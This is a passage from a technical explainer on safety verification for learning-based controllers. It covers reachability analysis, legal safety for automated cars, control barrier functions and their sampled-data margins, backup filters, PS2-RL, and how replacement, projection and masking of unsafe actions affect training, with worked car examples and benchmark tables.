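If the car takes a second step without new measurements, the speed is uncertain by 0.3 m/s instead of 0.25 m/s, and the zonotope has four generators instead of three. This growth reflects real uncertainty. Over-approximation adds further growth, which can be much faster. For example, suppose the dynamics rotate a square of states by 45° at each step, and a program encloses the result in an upright square before the next step. Each enclosure makes the sides √2 times as long. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed square's sides are 16 times as long as the true set's.

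Zonotopes avoid this error because a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope. But their lists of generators grow at every step, so programs eventually replace many small generators with fewer, larger ones, which loses some accuracy.

Nonlinear dynamics cause a further error. Air resistance, for example, grows with v². Over the range from 8 to 10 m/s, the straight line that touches v² at 9 is too low by 1 at either end, so a sound method has to add an error between 0 and 1. A larger set of states increases this error, which makes the next set larger. Althoff and Dolan need the reachable set to bound the error, but they can't compute that set without an error bound. They guess a bound by enlarging the previous step's error set by a factor of 1.8, compute the reachable set with it, and test whether the guess was large enough. If it wasn't, they treat the whole plan as unsafe.

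*Splitting* reduces the error by cutting the set into pieces and propagating each one separately. If the speed range above is cut at 9 m/s, each half has an error of at most 0.25, a quarter of the original. But the number of pieces doubles with each variable that is split, so halving the range of every variable produces 64 pieces with six variables and 1,024 with ten. Althoff and Dolan decided against splitting during driving because it would make the computing time unpredictable.

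Kochdumper and colleagues compute some reachable sets in advance, splitting the region of starting states to do so. They used 60 sets for a car with four state variables and 256 for a quadrotor with six, though a single set was enough for another quadrotor model with ten. Symmetry can greatly reduce the splitting needed. For example, a car handles the same way wherever it is and whichever way it faces, so its position and heading don't need to be split.

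### Safety when others are moving

Other road users move, so the check has to predict where they could be. If we know only that a vehicle's acceleration cannot exceed some limit, then after t seconds it could be anywhere in a circle of radius ½ × limit × t², centred on the point it would have reached at constant velocity. For a limit of 10 m/s², which Althoff and Dolan use as an illustration, the radius is 5 m after 1 s and 45 m after 3 s, so the circle soon covers the whole road. Krasowski warns that if the specification is too loose, only trivial actions pass the check, such as standing still at an intersection.

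Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich therefore aims for *legal safety*, a guarantee that the vehicle never causes a collision as long as others obey the traffic rules. Althoff and Dolan assume that other drivers stay on the road, don't reverse in their lane and don't exceed the speed limit by more than a set percentage. Leaving a rule out of the prediction keeps the check sound, because it only makes the predicted sets larger. If a vehicle visibly breaks a rule, the prediction stops applying that rule to it. The guarantee doesn't cover being hit from behind in a traffic jam, which the car can't prevent.

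*Passive safety*, used mainly for mobile robots, requires the robot to be at rest if a collision happens. It needs a limit on how fast others can move, but no traffic rules. However, a robot that stops in front of an approaching truck still satisfies it. Krasowski and colleagues describe both notions as weaker forms of safety that are common in practice, under which collisions that other agents make inevitable don't count against the robot.

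Pek and Althoff replace the fixed control-invariant set with an *invariably safe set* that changes as traffic moves. They approximate it from the inside with two kinds of states, those from which the car can brake in time and those from which it can swerve into the next lane. If the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car itself, braking is enough when the gap is at least

v²/2b − v₁²/2b₁ + vδ

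Here v and b are the car's speed and braking limit, v₁ and b₁ are those of the vehicle ahead, and δ is the reaction time. With the values from their driving experiments (b = 4 m/s², b₁ = 5 m/s², δ = 0.3 s), a car at 13.9 m/s needs a gap of 9.0 m behind a vehicle at the same speed and 28.3 m behind a stationary one.

### On the road and in recorded traffic

Althoff and Dolan tested their method in 2014 on a Cadillac that repeatedly made a double lane change at 7.5 m/s, partly over potholes and loose tarmac. Verifying the 7.5 s manoeuvre took 4.2 s on a laptop. That is fast enough for planned manoeuvres, but they estimate that reacting to a child stepping into the street would require the check to finish within about 0.1 s.

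The other traffic was virtual. When an oncoming vehicle was placed closer, the check rejected the lane change, and the car's previously verified plan was to stop behind the obstacle. The bounds on the disturbances were provisional, and some of the sensor bounds covered only 99.7% of the expected noise, so the proof was rigorous for the model but less certain for the actual car.

Pek and Althoff reduced the time to between 13 and 26 ms in three examples from 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swung from side to side. The planner drove the car towards a foam dummy car at about 10 m/s without reacting, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the car in front of the dummy. In the others, the car swerved around a simulated vehicle that had cut in and braked, and around a foam pedestrian. The car remained safe in all 127 experiments.

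They also recorded human driving on a 17 km route near Munich and ran the checks afterwards to see how often the method would intervene in ordinary traffic. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed. They examined each failure by hand and judged slightly under half justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. The most common cause of false alarms was that the prediction didn't yet include right-of-way rules. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by about 30%. This suggests the check is only mildly conservative, at least on a route where the driver usually had the right of way.

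Wang and Althoff applied the method to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which proposes a continuous sequence of accelerations and steering movements for the next 2 s. They used drone recordings of German motorways, split into 2,816 scenarios, and replaced one vehicle in each with a simulated car. The agent never caused a collision during training. However, a check took 473 ms on average, longer than the 400 ms interval at which the car was supposed to replan. They expect removing the Python parts of the software would make it faster. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the same kind of fail-safe ending for driving decisions made by a language model.

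Before training, Wang and Althoff tested the safety layer with random actions. The car never caused a collision, but 11.5% of the scenarios ended in collisions that were attributed to other vehicles. These vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not react to the simulated car, so real drivers would probably have avoided some of the crashes. In another 16.5%, the optimiser found no safe longitudinal plan from the starting position. A collision may still have been avoidable in these scenarios, because the check uses a simplified inner approximation of the invariably safe set. But the guarantee does not cover a car that starts outside the verified set, because the induction needs a safe starting state.

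## How do barrier functions turn safety into a limit on the action?

A barrier function generalises the car's margin d − v²/2b, the room left after full braking, to other systems. The function's rate of change depends on the action, so a limit on that rate gives an inequality that a controller can test at run time without computing a reachable set.

### From a margin to an inequality

Let h be a function of the state s that is non-negative exactly on a set C of safe states. The method assumes that the dynamics are *affine in the action*:

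ṡ = f(s) + g(s)a

Here ṡ is the rate of change of the state, f(s) is the drift when the action is zero, and g(s) describes how strongly each component of the action affects ṡ. Many vehicles and robots fit this form because forces and torques enter their equations of motion linearly. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate ∇h·(f + ga), where ∇h is the gradient of h.

In the 1940s Nagumo showed that a system without actions stays in C exactly when h isn't decreasing at any point on the boundary, provided the gradient isn't zero there. Some early methods for systems with actions required h never to decrease anywhere in C, which is stricter than necessary. It would force the car to brake fully at any distance from the wall. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the modern condition, which lets h decrease, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero:

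∇h(s)·(f(s) + g(s)a) + α(h(s)) ≥ 0

The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0. If every state in C has an action within the actuator limits that satisfies the condition, h is a *control barrier function*. The simplest choice for α(h) is a constant times h, and from here on α means that constant. After t seconds, h is then at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so it can shrink towards zero but never fall below it.

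For the car, h = d − v²/10 changes at the rate −v(1 + a/5), so the condition becomes

−v − va/5 + αh ≥ 0

At 9.3 m and 9 m/s, h is 1.2 and the limit is a ≤ (1.2α − 9)/1.8. With α = 1 this is −4.33 m/s², so the car has to brake almost fully. With α = 10 it is 1.67 m/s², so the car may speed up. A car cruising at 9 m/s has to start slowing down 17.1 m from the wall if α = 1, but 9.0 m from it if α = 10. A smaller α therefore makes the car respond earlier and more gently, and makes the check more conservative.

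### Finding the nearest permissible action

In any given state, everything in the condition except a is a known number, so the condition has the form c + w·a ≥ 0. The actions that satisfy it form a half-space, and testing one of them takes a single dot product. If an action fails, the filter can look for the nearest one that passes:

minimise ‖a − a_proposed‖² subject to c + w·a ≥ 0 and the actuator limits.

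This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It is small because its only unknowns are the components of the action, and a robot arm's action might have seven.

Suppose a robot controls its velocity (a₁, a₂) directly and has to stay outside a circle of radius 1 m around the origin. We can use h = x² + y² − 1 with α = 1. At (1.2, 1.6), h is 3 and the condition is 2.4a₁ + 3.2a₂ + 3 ≥ 0. If the policy proposes (−2, 0), the left side is −1.8. The shortest correction is at right angles to the boundary of the half-space:

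(−2, 0) + 1.8/(2.4² + 3.2²) × (2.4, 3.2) = (−1.73, 0.36)

The robot keeps most of its speed but veers away from the obstacle.

The same program can also include a second inequality that drives the system towards its goal, as in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016). If this inequality conflicts with the safety condition, the program can relax it, with a penalty, but cannot relax the safety condition. For example, adaptive cruise control slows below the driver's chosen speed when necessary to keep its distance from the car ahead.

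### The gap between two checks

The guarantee requires the condition to hold at every instant, but a digital controller checks it only at intervals and holds the action constant in between. For the car at 9.3 m, the condition with α = 10 allows an acceleration of 1.667 m/s², but the most the car can safely hold for a 0.1 s step is about 1.608 m/s². At 1.667 m/s², h initially falls at 12 m/s, the fastest rate the condition allows. The car gains speed during the step, so h falls slightly faster and ends at −0.011 m. Even with full braking from then on, the car would hit the wall at 0.33 m/s.

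A larger α makes the error worse. With α = 20, the limit would be 8.3 m/s², so the check would accept the maximum of 3 m/s² and leave the car 26 cm short of the room it needs. The same α would be safe if the controller checked and corrected the action continuously.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, repair this with a margin. For a time step T, their strongest version requires

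∇h·(f + ga) ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη

where γ is at most 1 and η bounds how quickly the rate of change of h can itself fall during the step. They prove that h then stays non-negative throughout the step as well as at the end. For the car, the rate falls by a + a²/5 per second, which is at most 4.8 (at a = 3), so the margin is 0.24. With γ = 1, the limit drops from 1.667 to 1.53 m/s², safely below 1.608.

The margin can also make the check reject every action, including safe ones. After one step at 1.53 m/s², h is down to 1.4 cm, and the condition requires it to increase, but full braking can only keep it constant. Full braking is still safe, so the controller needs it as a fallback. The check rejects it because η is computed for an acceleration of 3 m/s² even when the car is braking. Computing η for the proposed action would recover the exact limit of 1.608 m/s², but the condition would then contain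 a² and no longer be linear.

For the car, the margin takes up 2.4 cm, and halving the time step would reduce this to 6 mm. Breeden and colleagues prove that this margin is at most half as large as the one from a refined version of earlier methods. In simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, their conditions let the systems complete tasks that an older margin made impossible. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) avoids derivatives. Its condition resembles those for discrete-time systems, with an added margin that keeps the system safe between samples.

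### When no action satisfies the condition

A plausible h can fail because the actuators are too weak. One barrier that Ames and colleagues use for cruise control keeps a minimum time gap τ to the vehicle ahead, with h = d − τv. Suppose we apply it to the car and the wall, with τ = 1 s. At 9 m and 9 m/s, h is zero and the condition requires braking at 9 m/s² or more, but the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². The car could still stop safely in 8.1 m, but no available action satisfies the condition. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that input limits can leave no admissible action in a given state even when a barrier function is known.

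One remedy is to build the limits into h. Ames and colleagues start with a measure of safety, such as the distance to the wall, and an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking. They define h as the lowest value the measure would reach if the manoeuvre began now. For the car, this gives h = d − v²/(2b).

Another difficulty is that the action may not affect h immediately. If h is simply the distance d, its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain a. The acceleration appears only in the second derivative. An *exponential* barrier function handles this in stages. It defines a new function h₁ = ḣ + p₁h, where p₁ is a positive constant, and applies the usual condition to h₁ with a second constant p₂. For the car this gives

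a ≤ p₁p₂d − (p₁ + p₂)v

If h and h₁ both start non-negative and the condition always holds, h stays non-negative. Ames and colleagues describe a simulation in which a two-legged robot used barriers of this kind to place its feet on stepping stones. It used this kind because motor torques affect a foot's position only through the foot's acceleration.

This construction doesn't account for actuator limits. With p₁ = p₂ = 3, the car at 9.3 m and 9 m/s gets an acceleration limit of 29.7 m/s², so the check accepts full acceleration. Staying safe would later require more braking force than the car can deliver.

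Barriers can also conflict with each other. Suppose the wall's barrier requires a ≤ −4.33, while a second rule forbids braking harder than 3 m/s² because another vehicle is close behind. The agent can obey either rule alone, but no action satisfies both. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, give an exact test for conditions of the form cᵢ + wᵢ·a ≥ 0. The conditions are compatible if and only if every weighted sum of their left-hand sides, with non-negative weights that cancel the action terms, leaves a non-negative constant. Here the conditions are −7.8 − 1.8a ≥ 0 and 3 + a ≥ 0. Adding 1.8 times the second to the first cancels a and leaves −2.4, which proves the conflict.

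Cohen and colleagues also identify a class of problems in which conflicts can't occur. In these problems, each output, such as a position or an angle, must stay within its own range, and the system has one action component per output and can steer the outputs independently. The action terms then cancel only between the upper and lower limits of the same output, which leaves a positive constant. However, the result doesn't cover limits on the actions themselves.

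*Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) includes input limits. At every sample, its method computes how far the current distance constraints are from conflicting. It then simulates several accelerations one step ahead and uses the predicted margins to choose the command it passes to the quadratic program. This gives early warning of a conflict, but looking one step ahead is weaker than verifying a whole region of states in advance.

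### Finding a barrier and proving that it works

Applying a barrier function takes little computation, but finding one is much harder. If the dynamics and h are polynomials, a computer can search for h with sum-of-squares programming, which Dai and colleagues also used to certify robot postures. Let ρ be a polynomial that is non-negative on the acceptable states, and β a known polynomial controller that respects the actuator limits. Ames and colleagues require two expressions to be sums of squares, and therefore never negative:

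−h − ε + s₁ρ
∇h·(f + gβ) + αh − s₂h

Here ε is a small positive constant, and s₁ and s₂ are sums of squares that the program must also find. The first expression ensures that h is negative wherever ρ is negative, so C contains only acceptable states. The second ensures that β satisfies the barrier condition wherever h ≥ 0. The unknowns h and s₂ multiply each other, so the program can't optimise everything at once. It fixes one, solves for the other, and repeats.

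For the narrower case of a linear system that must stay outside an ellipsoid, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact test in the form of a matrix inequality. The inequality holds if and only if every state outside the ellipsoid has an action that satisfies the barrier condition. If the system can rest at the ellipsoid's centre, the test gives the same result for every α, so changing α can't fix a barrier that fails. The test assumes a single barrier and no bounds on the action.

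Neural networks can represent a wider range of barriers. Training only encourages a network to satisfy the condition, so someone still has to prove that it does so at every point. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. On each simplex they do the following:

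1. Compute linear functions that bound the network's value and gradient from above and below.
2. Bound the dynamics in the same way, and combine the results into a linear lower bound on the barrier condition.
3. Accept the simplex if the bounds prove the condition, or reject the barrier if they prove a violation.
4. If neither is possible, cut the simplex in half along its longest edge and repeat.

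They verified all six networks they tested. Two of these, each with two layers of 64 neurons, took 1.7 and 5.8 s. The solver dReal, which works with a numerical tolerance, took 635 and 1,820 s on the same networks and timed out on two others. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 s. The slowest case took 36 minutes and required more than three million regions, although its network had only two layers of 64 neurons. Verification time therefore depends on more than network size, and the number of regions can grow quickly when the condition holds by only a small margin.

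### Rolling a fallback policy forward

A *backup barrier function* avoids having to find a large control-invariant set. It needs only a small one, the *base set*, and a fallback policy that can reach it. As in predicting to a safe ending, C contains the states from which the fallback policy safely reaches the base set within T seconds. The difference is that the prediction now produces inequalities on the action instead of a yes or no:

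1. Simulate the fallback policy from the present state for T seconds.
2. At a series of moments along the simulation, compute the safety margin and how it would change if the present state were slightly different.
3. Use the chain rule to turn each result into a linear inequality on the present action, and add one that keeps the end of the simulation in the base set.
4. Solve a quadratic program for the nearest action that satisfies them all.

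In a simulation of full braking, the car stops after 8.1 m. If it were going 0.1 m/s faster when braking began, it would stop 0.18 m closer to the wall. The ratio of these two changes is the factor of 1.8 in the car's condition.

Inside C, the fallback policy's action satisfies all the inequalities, so the program always has a solution within the actuator limits. The method also usually avoids the problem with higher derivatives, because changing the current acceleration changes the simulated position at later times.

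The sampling gap returns in two places. First, the program can check the simulation at only finitely many moments, so a violation could occur between checks. *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that this relaxes the true safe set. Second, the real fallback policy would hold each action constant between updates, so *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) simulates it that way.

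The method can override safe actions because it judges safety by the fallback manoeuvre, not the intended one. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot in a hallway where an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback policy was to hide in a side pocket. With a backup barrier function, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. The same happened with *model predictive shielding*, which follows the intended policy for one step if the fallback policy would still work afterwards. A third filter, *gatekeeper*, searches for the latest moment at which the robot could still switch to the fallback policy, and it let the robot leave after the obstacle had passed and reach the goal. Gatekeeper left the intended action unchanged in 87.5% of steps, compared with 55.3% for shielding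 and 28.8% for the backup barrier. These are averages over only five trials, but *Backup-Based Safety Filters* also proves that gatekeeper accepts the intended action wherever shielding does.

All three filters depend on how good the fallback policy is, and several 2026 papers propose ways to enlarge the safe set it provides. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) computes a larger base set and a controller for it in advance. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the safe set during operation by storing parts of earlier fallback trajectories.

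### Learning the fallback policy: PS2-RL

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use a two-phase method, PS2-RL, to train the fallback policy instead of designing it by hand.

The first phase starts with a base set around a resting point or steady motion, and a simple linear controller provably keeps the system inside this set. Reinforcement learning then trains a fallback policy to reach the set from elsewhere. The reward is βᴺ if the policy arrives safely after N steps, where β is between 0 and 1, and zero if it fails, so the policy learns to arrive safely and quickly. Nobody has to verify this policy, because the filter simulates it from the current state at every step. A poor fallback policy makes C smaller but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

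The second phase trains the policy that performs the task. Its last layer is the quadratic program, which projects each proposed action onto the permissible set. Gradients can pass through this layer during training, so the policy learns to work within the limits.

The main theorem guarantees that if the system starts in C, every action stays within the actuator limits and every sampled state is safe, whatever the task policy's network outputs. Safety between samples requires additional conditions on the control rate. The theorem assumes deterministic, exactly known dynamics that are affine in the action, and exact enforcement of the inequalities. Another theorem shows that if the network can approximate any policy in a given class, then the network and projection together can still approximate every policy in that class that satisfies the inequalities.

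Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks whose reference paths deliberately leave the safe set. In one, a vehicle with three state variables follows a path that swings 2.5 m to either side, but has to stay within 1.8 m of the centre. In the other, a quadrotor with ten state variables flies a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 m under a 3 m ceiling. They compared it with seven baselines, training each method 10 times and testing each result in 1,000 episodes:

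| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned fallback | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed fallback | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| CBF-RL (explicit barrier function) | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
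| High penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Low penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Constrained training (SAC-Lagrangian) | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained training (CPO) | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

Some tracking error is unavoidable because following the reference exactly would be unsafe. A vehicle that tracked its path perfectly up to the edge of the lane would still have a sideways error of about 0.35 m. The agent with a high penalty had no safety guarantee, and it was safe in every vehicle episode but not in every quadrotor episode.

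The learned fallback policy accounts for much of the improvement. Near the ceiling, it could recover the quadrotor from 69.3% of the tested states, compared with 35.5% for the hand-designed policy. CBF-RL did badly on this task because rotation affects only higher derivatives of the quadrotor's height than thrust does. CBF-RL's barrier condition could therefore limit only the thrust, and did not use rotation to avoid the ceiling.

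Removing the projection layer after training left no quadrotor episodes safe. Adding it only after training kept every episode safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when the layer was used during training.

Adding two walls to the quadrotor task raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 ms. The method avoids a grid over the state space, so the computation it needs doesn't grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten variables is few for a robot with many joints, however, and Yun and colleagues have not tried the method on hardware. In their experiments the guarantee and the simulation used the same dynamics, so the perfect safety record confirms that the filter works as designed but is little evidence of how well it would work with an inaccurate model. They suggest using a differentiable simulator for systems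 without explicit equations, but the inequalities would then be approximate and need extra margins.

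## What happens to an action that fails the check?

A robot can't skip a control step, so if the check rejects the policy's action, the safety filter has to send the actuators a different one. Krasowski and colleagues sort the ways of doing this into *replacement*, *projection* and *masking*. All three give the same hard guarantee, because only verified actions reach the actuators. They differ in how much they change the policy's behaviour and how well a policy can learn while they are active.

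### Three ways to correct an action

Replacement discards the rejected action and uses one that doesn't depend on it:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

Here φ is the safety function, which is 1 for verified actions, and ψ(s) is a verified action for the state s. ψ(s) can come from a fallback policy or from a random draw among the verified actions. A random draw requires knowing the verified set, so a fallback policy may be the only practical option when the situation is complex and time is short.

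Projection uses the verified action closest to the proposed one:

executed action = the â that minimises ‖a − â‖ subject to φ(s, â) = 1

With a barrier function as the constraint, this is the quadratic program described above.

Masking avoids rejections by mapping everything the policy can output into the verified set. In the simplest version, the actuators allow a range from l to u, the verified range runs from l′ to u′, and the filter rescales one to the other:

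executed action = l′ + (a − l)(u′ − l′)/(u − l)

Take the car that is 9.3 m from the wall at 9 m/s, with a verified range of [−5, 1.60], and suppose the policy proposes 2 m/s². Replacement by full braking gives −5, projection gives 1.60, and masking gives −5 + 7 × 6.6/8 = 0.775. (Krasowski and colleagues state the masking formula for ranges with the same centre. These two have different centres, but the formula still maps one onto the other.)

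Masking also changes proposals that would have passed. For example, a proposal of 1 becomes −0.05. The policy can still produce every verified acceleration, but it has to output 3 to get 1.60.

The choice of correction also affects what the car can do next:

| Correction | Acceleration | Speed after 0.1 s | Highest permissible acceleration at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by full braking | −5 m/s² | 8.50 m/s | 1.977 m/s² |
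| Masking | 0.775 m/s² | 9.08 m/s | −4.121 m/s² |
| Projection | 1.60 m/s² | 9.16 m/s | −4.992 m/s² |

Projection stays closest to the proposal, but it uses up nearly all the spare room, so the car then has to brake almost fully. Krasowski and colleagues found the same problem in their experiments, where projecting to the edge of the verified set often left a small set for the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row shrank it quickly. They suggest projecting to a point further inside the set, which would also protect against rounding errors.

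### Projection around obstacles

Finding the nearest permissible action is harder when obstacles make the permissible set non-convex. Kochdumper and colleagues' method computes where all available actions could take the system and tracks which action leads where.

In the car example, the acceleration can be written as a = −1 + 4α, with α between −1 and 1. The car then needs 8.816 + 0.732α + 0.016α² metres of room, including the distance covered during the step. This must not exceed 9.3 metres, which limits α to about 0.65. The proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² corresponds to α = 0.75, so it exceeds the limit.

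A polynomial zonotope does the same for systems with many state variables. The factors that describe the action also help describe the reachable states, so the condition for avoiding an obstacle becomes a polynomial inequality in those factors. Disturbances and approximation errors have their own factors, and the inequality must hold for every value those factors can take.

The reachable set avoids a flat-sided obstacle if it lies beyond any one of the obstacle's sides, so the optimiser has a 0-or-1 variable for each side that determines whether that side's inequality applies. This makes the projection a *mixed-integer program*, which is NP-hard to solve in general. Kochdumper and colleagues reduce the computation by enclosing the polynomial zonotopes in ordinary ones, which makes the inequalities linear, and by merging similar inequalities. Both steps keep the check sound but make it more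 conservative.

Without the filter, the agent collided in 10 of 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and reached its goal in 1,907. With the filter, it never collided and reached its goal in 1,925, and the optimisation took 0.043 s on average. On the onboard computer of a small real racing car, the optimisation took 0.14 s, and the car drove around an obstacle that it hit without the filter. For a simulated quadrotor, the safe region was convex, so the optimisation required no 0-or-1 variables and took 0.004 s on average.

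In another test, a quadrotor flew through 100 simulated tunnels full of obstacles. The filter changed the action in 5,078 of 5,760 steps, or 88%. The average change was 1.13 m/s, compared with 1.22 m/s for an earlier method that searches for a safe action by random sampling. The filter therefore determines much of the flight, so it matters whether the policy can learn to need fewer corrections.

### What corrections do to exploration and gradients

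During training, a correction changes which actions the agent tries. Suppose the car's policy draws its accelerations from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. About 79% of the proposals exceed 1.60. Projection changes all of these to 1.60, so the agent learns much more about the boundary than about the interior. Replacing them with full braking makes 79% of the actions −5. Random replacement spreads them evenly over the verified range, which encourages exploration but makes it harder for the agent to use what it has learned. Masking keeps the shape of the distribution but changes its mean to 0.775 and its standard deviation to about 0.41.

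Corrections also affect the gradient, which indicates how the policy should change to earn more reward. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers training in which the gradient passes through the filter. By the chain rule,

effect of the proposal on reward = effect of the executed action on reward × ∂(executed action)/∂(proposal)

For the car, the last factor is 0.825 under masking. Under projection it is zero for rejected proposals, because 2 and 2.1 both project to 1.60. It is also zero when full braking replaces the proposal. In both cases, the gradient contains no information about how to improve a rejected proposal.

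With several action components, projection usually loses only part of the gradient. At a flat boundary, moving a rejected proposal along the boundary changes the executed action, but moving it towards or away from the boundary doesn't. At a corner, a whole wedge of proposals can lead to the same action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. Proposals that lead to the same action earn the same reward, however far they are from the permissible set, so the reward is flat across them for a learner that treats the filter as part of the environment. For a learner that treats the filter as part of the policy, the gradient itself is zero in the directions that don't change the executed action.

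A penalty for corrections can restore the missing information. If it is proportional to the size of the correction, a proposal of 2 receives a penalty of 0.4 units and a proposal of 3 receives 1.4, so training pushes the policy towards the permissible range. A constant penalty doesn't distinguish between 2 and 3, but it still makes both worse than an accepted proposal.

The learner must also record an action for each reward, either the proposed one or the executed one. *On-policy* algorithms assume that the current policy produced the recorded actions, which is false if the learner records the filter's substitutes. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from actions that the current policy did not produce.

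### An early benchmark and its successors

Krasowski and colleagues compared the corrections on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The pendulum has one action component and two state variables, and the quadrotor has two action components and six state variables. They used five common learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO) and trained each configuration ten times. Two of the five algorithms chose from a finite list of actions.

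The agents with a filter never violated the safety rule. Those without one still violated it during training, even after their performance had levelled off. On the quadrotor task, random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection. Adding a constant penalty for corrections improved both methods, raising their rewards above the unfiltered agents' average. Recording the executed action helped projection but made replacement worse, possibly because replacement changes the action more. With projection, small numerical errors also sometimes left the optimiser without a solution.

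Masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor. This early version could only use boxes, which fit the quadrotor's permissible set badly. Stolz and colleagues later developed three masks for other convex sets:

- The *ray mask* moves each action towards the centre of the permissible set, in proportion to the room available in that direction. Suppose a car's actuators allow −5 to 5 m/s² in each direction, but its tyres limit the total to 5 m/s². The action (4, 4) is 80% of the way to the corner of the actuators' square, so the mask moves it to 80% of the way to the edge of the disc, (2.83, 2.83). The action (4, 0) stays the same.
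- The *generator mask* lets the policy output the factors of a zonotope instead of an action. For the hexagon with generators (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the policy outputs three numbers, and (0.5, −1, 1) produces the action (2, −1). So does (1, −0.5, 0), which means that different outputs can have the same effect.
- The *distributional mask* cuts off the part of the policy's probability distribution that lies outside the permissible set and rescales the rest. Sampling from the result requires a random walk of n³ steps for n action components.

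The ray mask leaves PPO's gradient formula unchanged, because it maps actions one to one and doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. The exact gradient for the distributional mask is too hard to compute, so Stolz and colleagues use an approximation.

They tested the masks with PPO on four tasks. In Seeker, an agent has to reach a goal behind an obstacle. Two tasks involve stabilising quadrotors, and in Walker2D a two-legged robot has to walk without exceeding a limit on the combined power of its joints. The last limit isn't a safety rule, but it restricts the actions in the same way. The table shows the average return, which is the total reward per episode, after training:

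| | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate share of actions allowed | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| No correction | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

Masking and replacement were about equally good on the quadrotors, but masking was clearly better on the other two tasks. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 993 for the ray mask on Walker2D. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has an advantage when the permissible share of actions isn't too small. Walker2D doesn't fit this pattern, since it has the smallest permissible share but masking has its largest advantage there.

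On Walker2D, computation took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as without correction, 2.5 times as long with replacement and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. The distributional mask was about 170 times slower, so it was left out. All three masks need a convex set of actions, so a policy using one can't choose between the two ways around an obstacle.

These results don't establish a general ranking, because Krasowski and colleagues tested masking only with boxes, and Stolz and colleagues used only one learning algorithm and did not test projection. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites the earlier benchmark in favour of replacement. But it objects that replacement actions from a fallback controller or a random draw are not chosen for how well they serve the goal, and it proposes a predictive shield for agents that learn a model of their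 environment.

### When no action passes

A filter can fail to find a substitute even though one exists, for example because the optimiser runs out of time or the check is too conservative. The system can then continue with the last verified plan, which still ends safely. Kochdumper and colleagues also reserve a fixed time for the computation and start the check from the states the system could be in when that time is up.

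If the permissible set really is empty, as it is for the car 8 m from the wall at 9 m/s, no correction can restore the guarantee. Full braking is still the best choice because it reduces the impact speed to 1 m/s, but it isn't safe.

Designers can rule out this situation by proving *realizability*, which is stronger than *satisfiability*. Let φ(a, o, h) now mean that action a obeys all the rules, given the observation o and the filter's record h of what has happened so far. Kim and colleagues distinguish the two properties by their quantifiers, which for a single step amount to:

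- satisfiable: there exist o, h and a such that φ(a, o, h) holds
- realizable: for every o and h, there exists an a such that φ(a, o, h) holds

The car's stopping rule is satisfiable, since braking at 9.3 m obeys it. The rule is realizable over the car's control-invariant set, where the distance is at least v²/10, but not over all distances and speeds, because no action obeys it at a distance of 8 m and a speed of 9 m/s.

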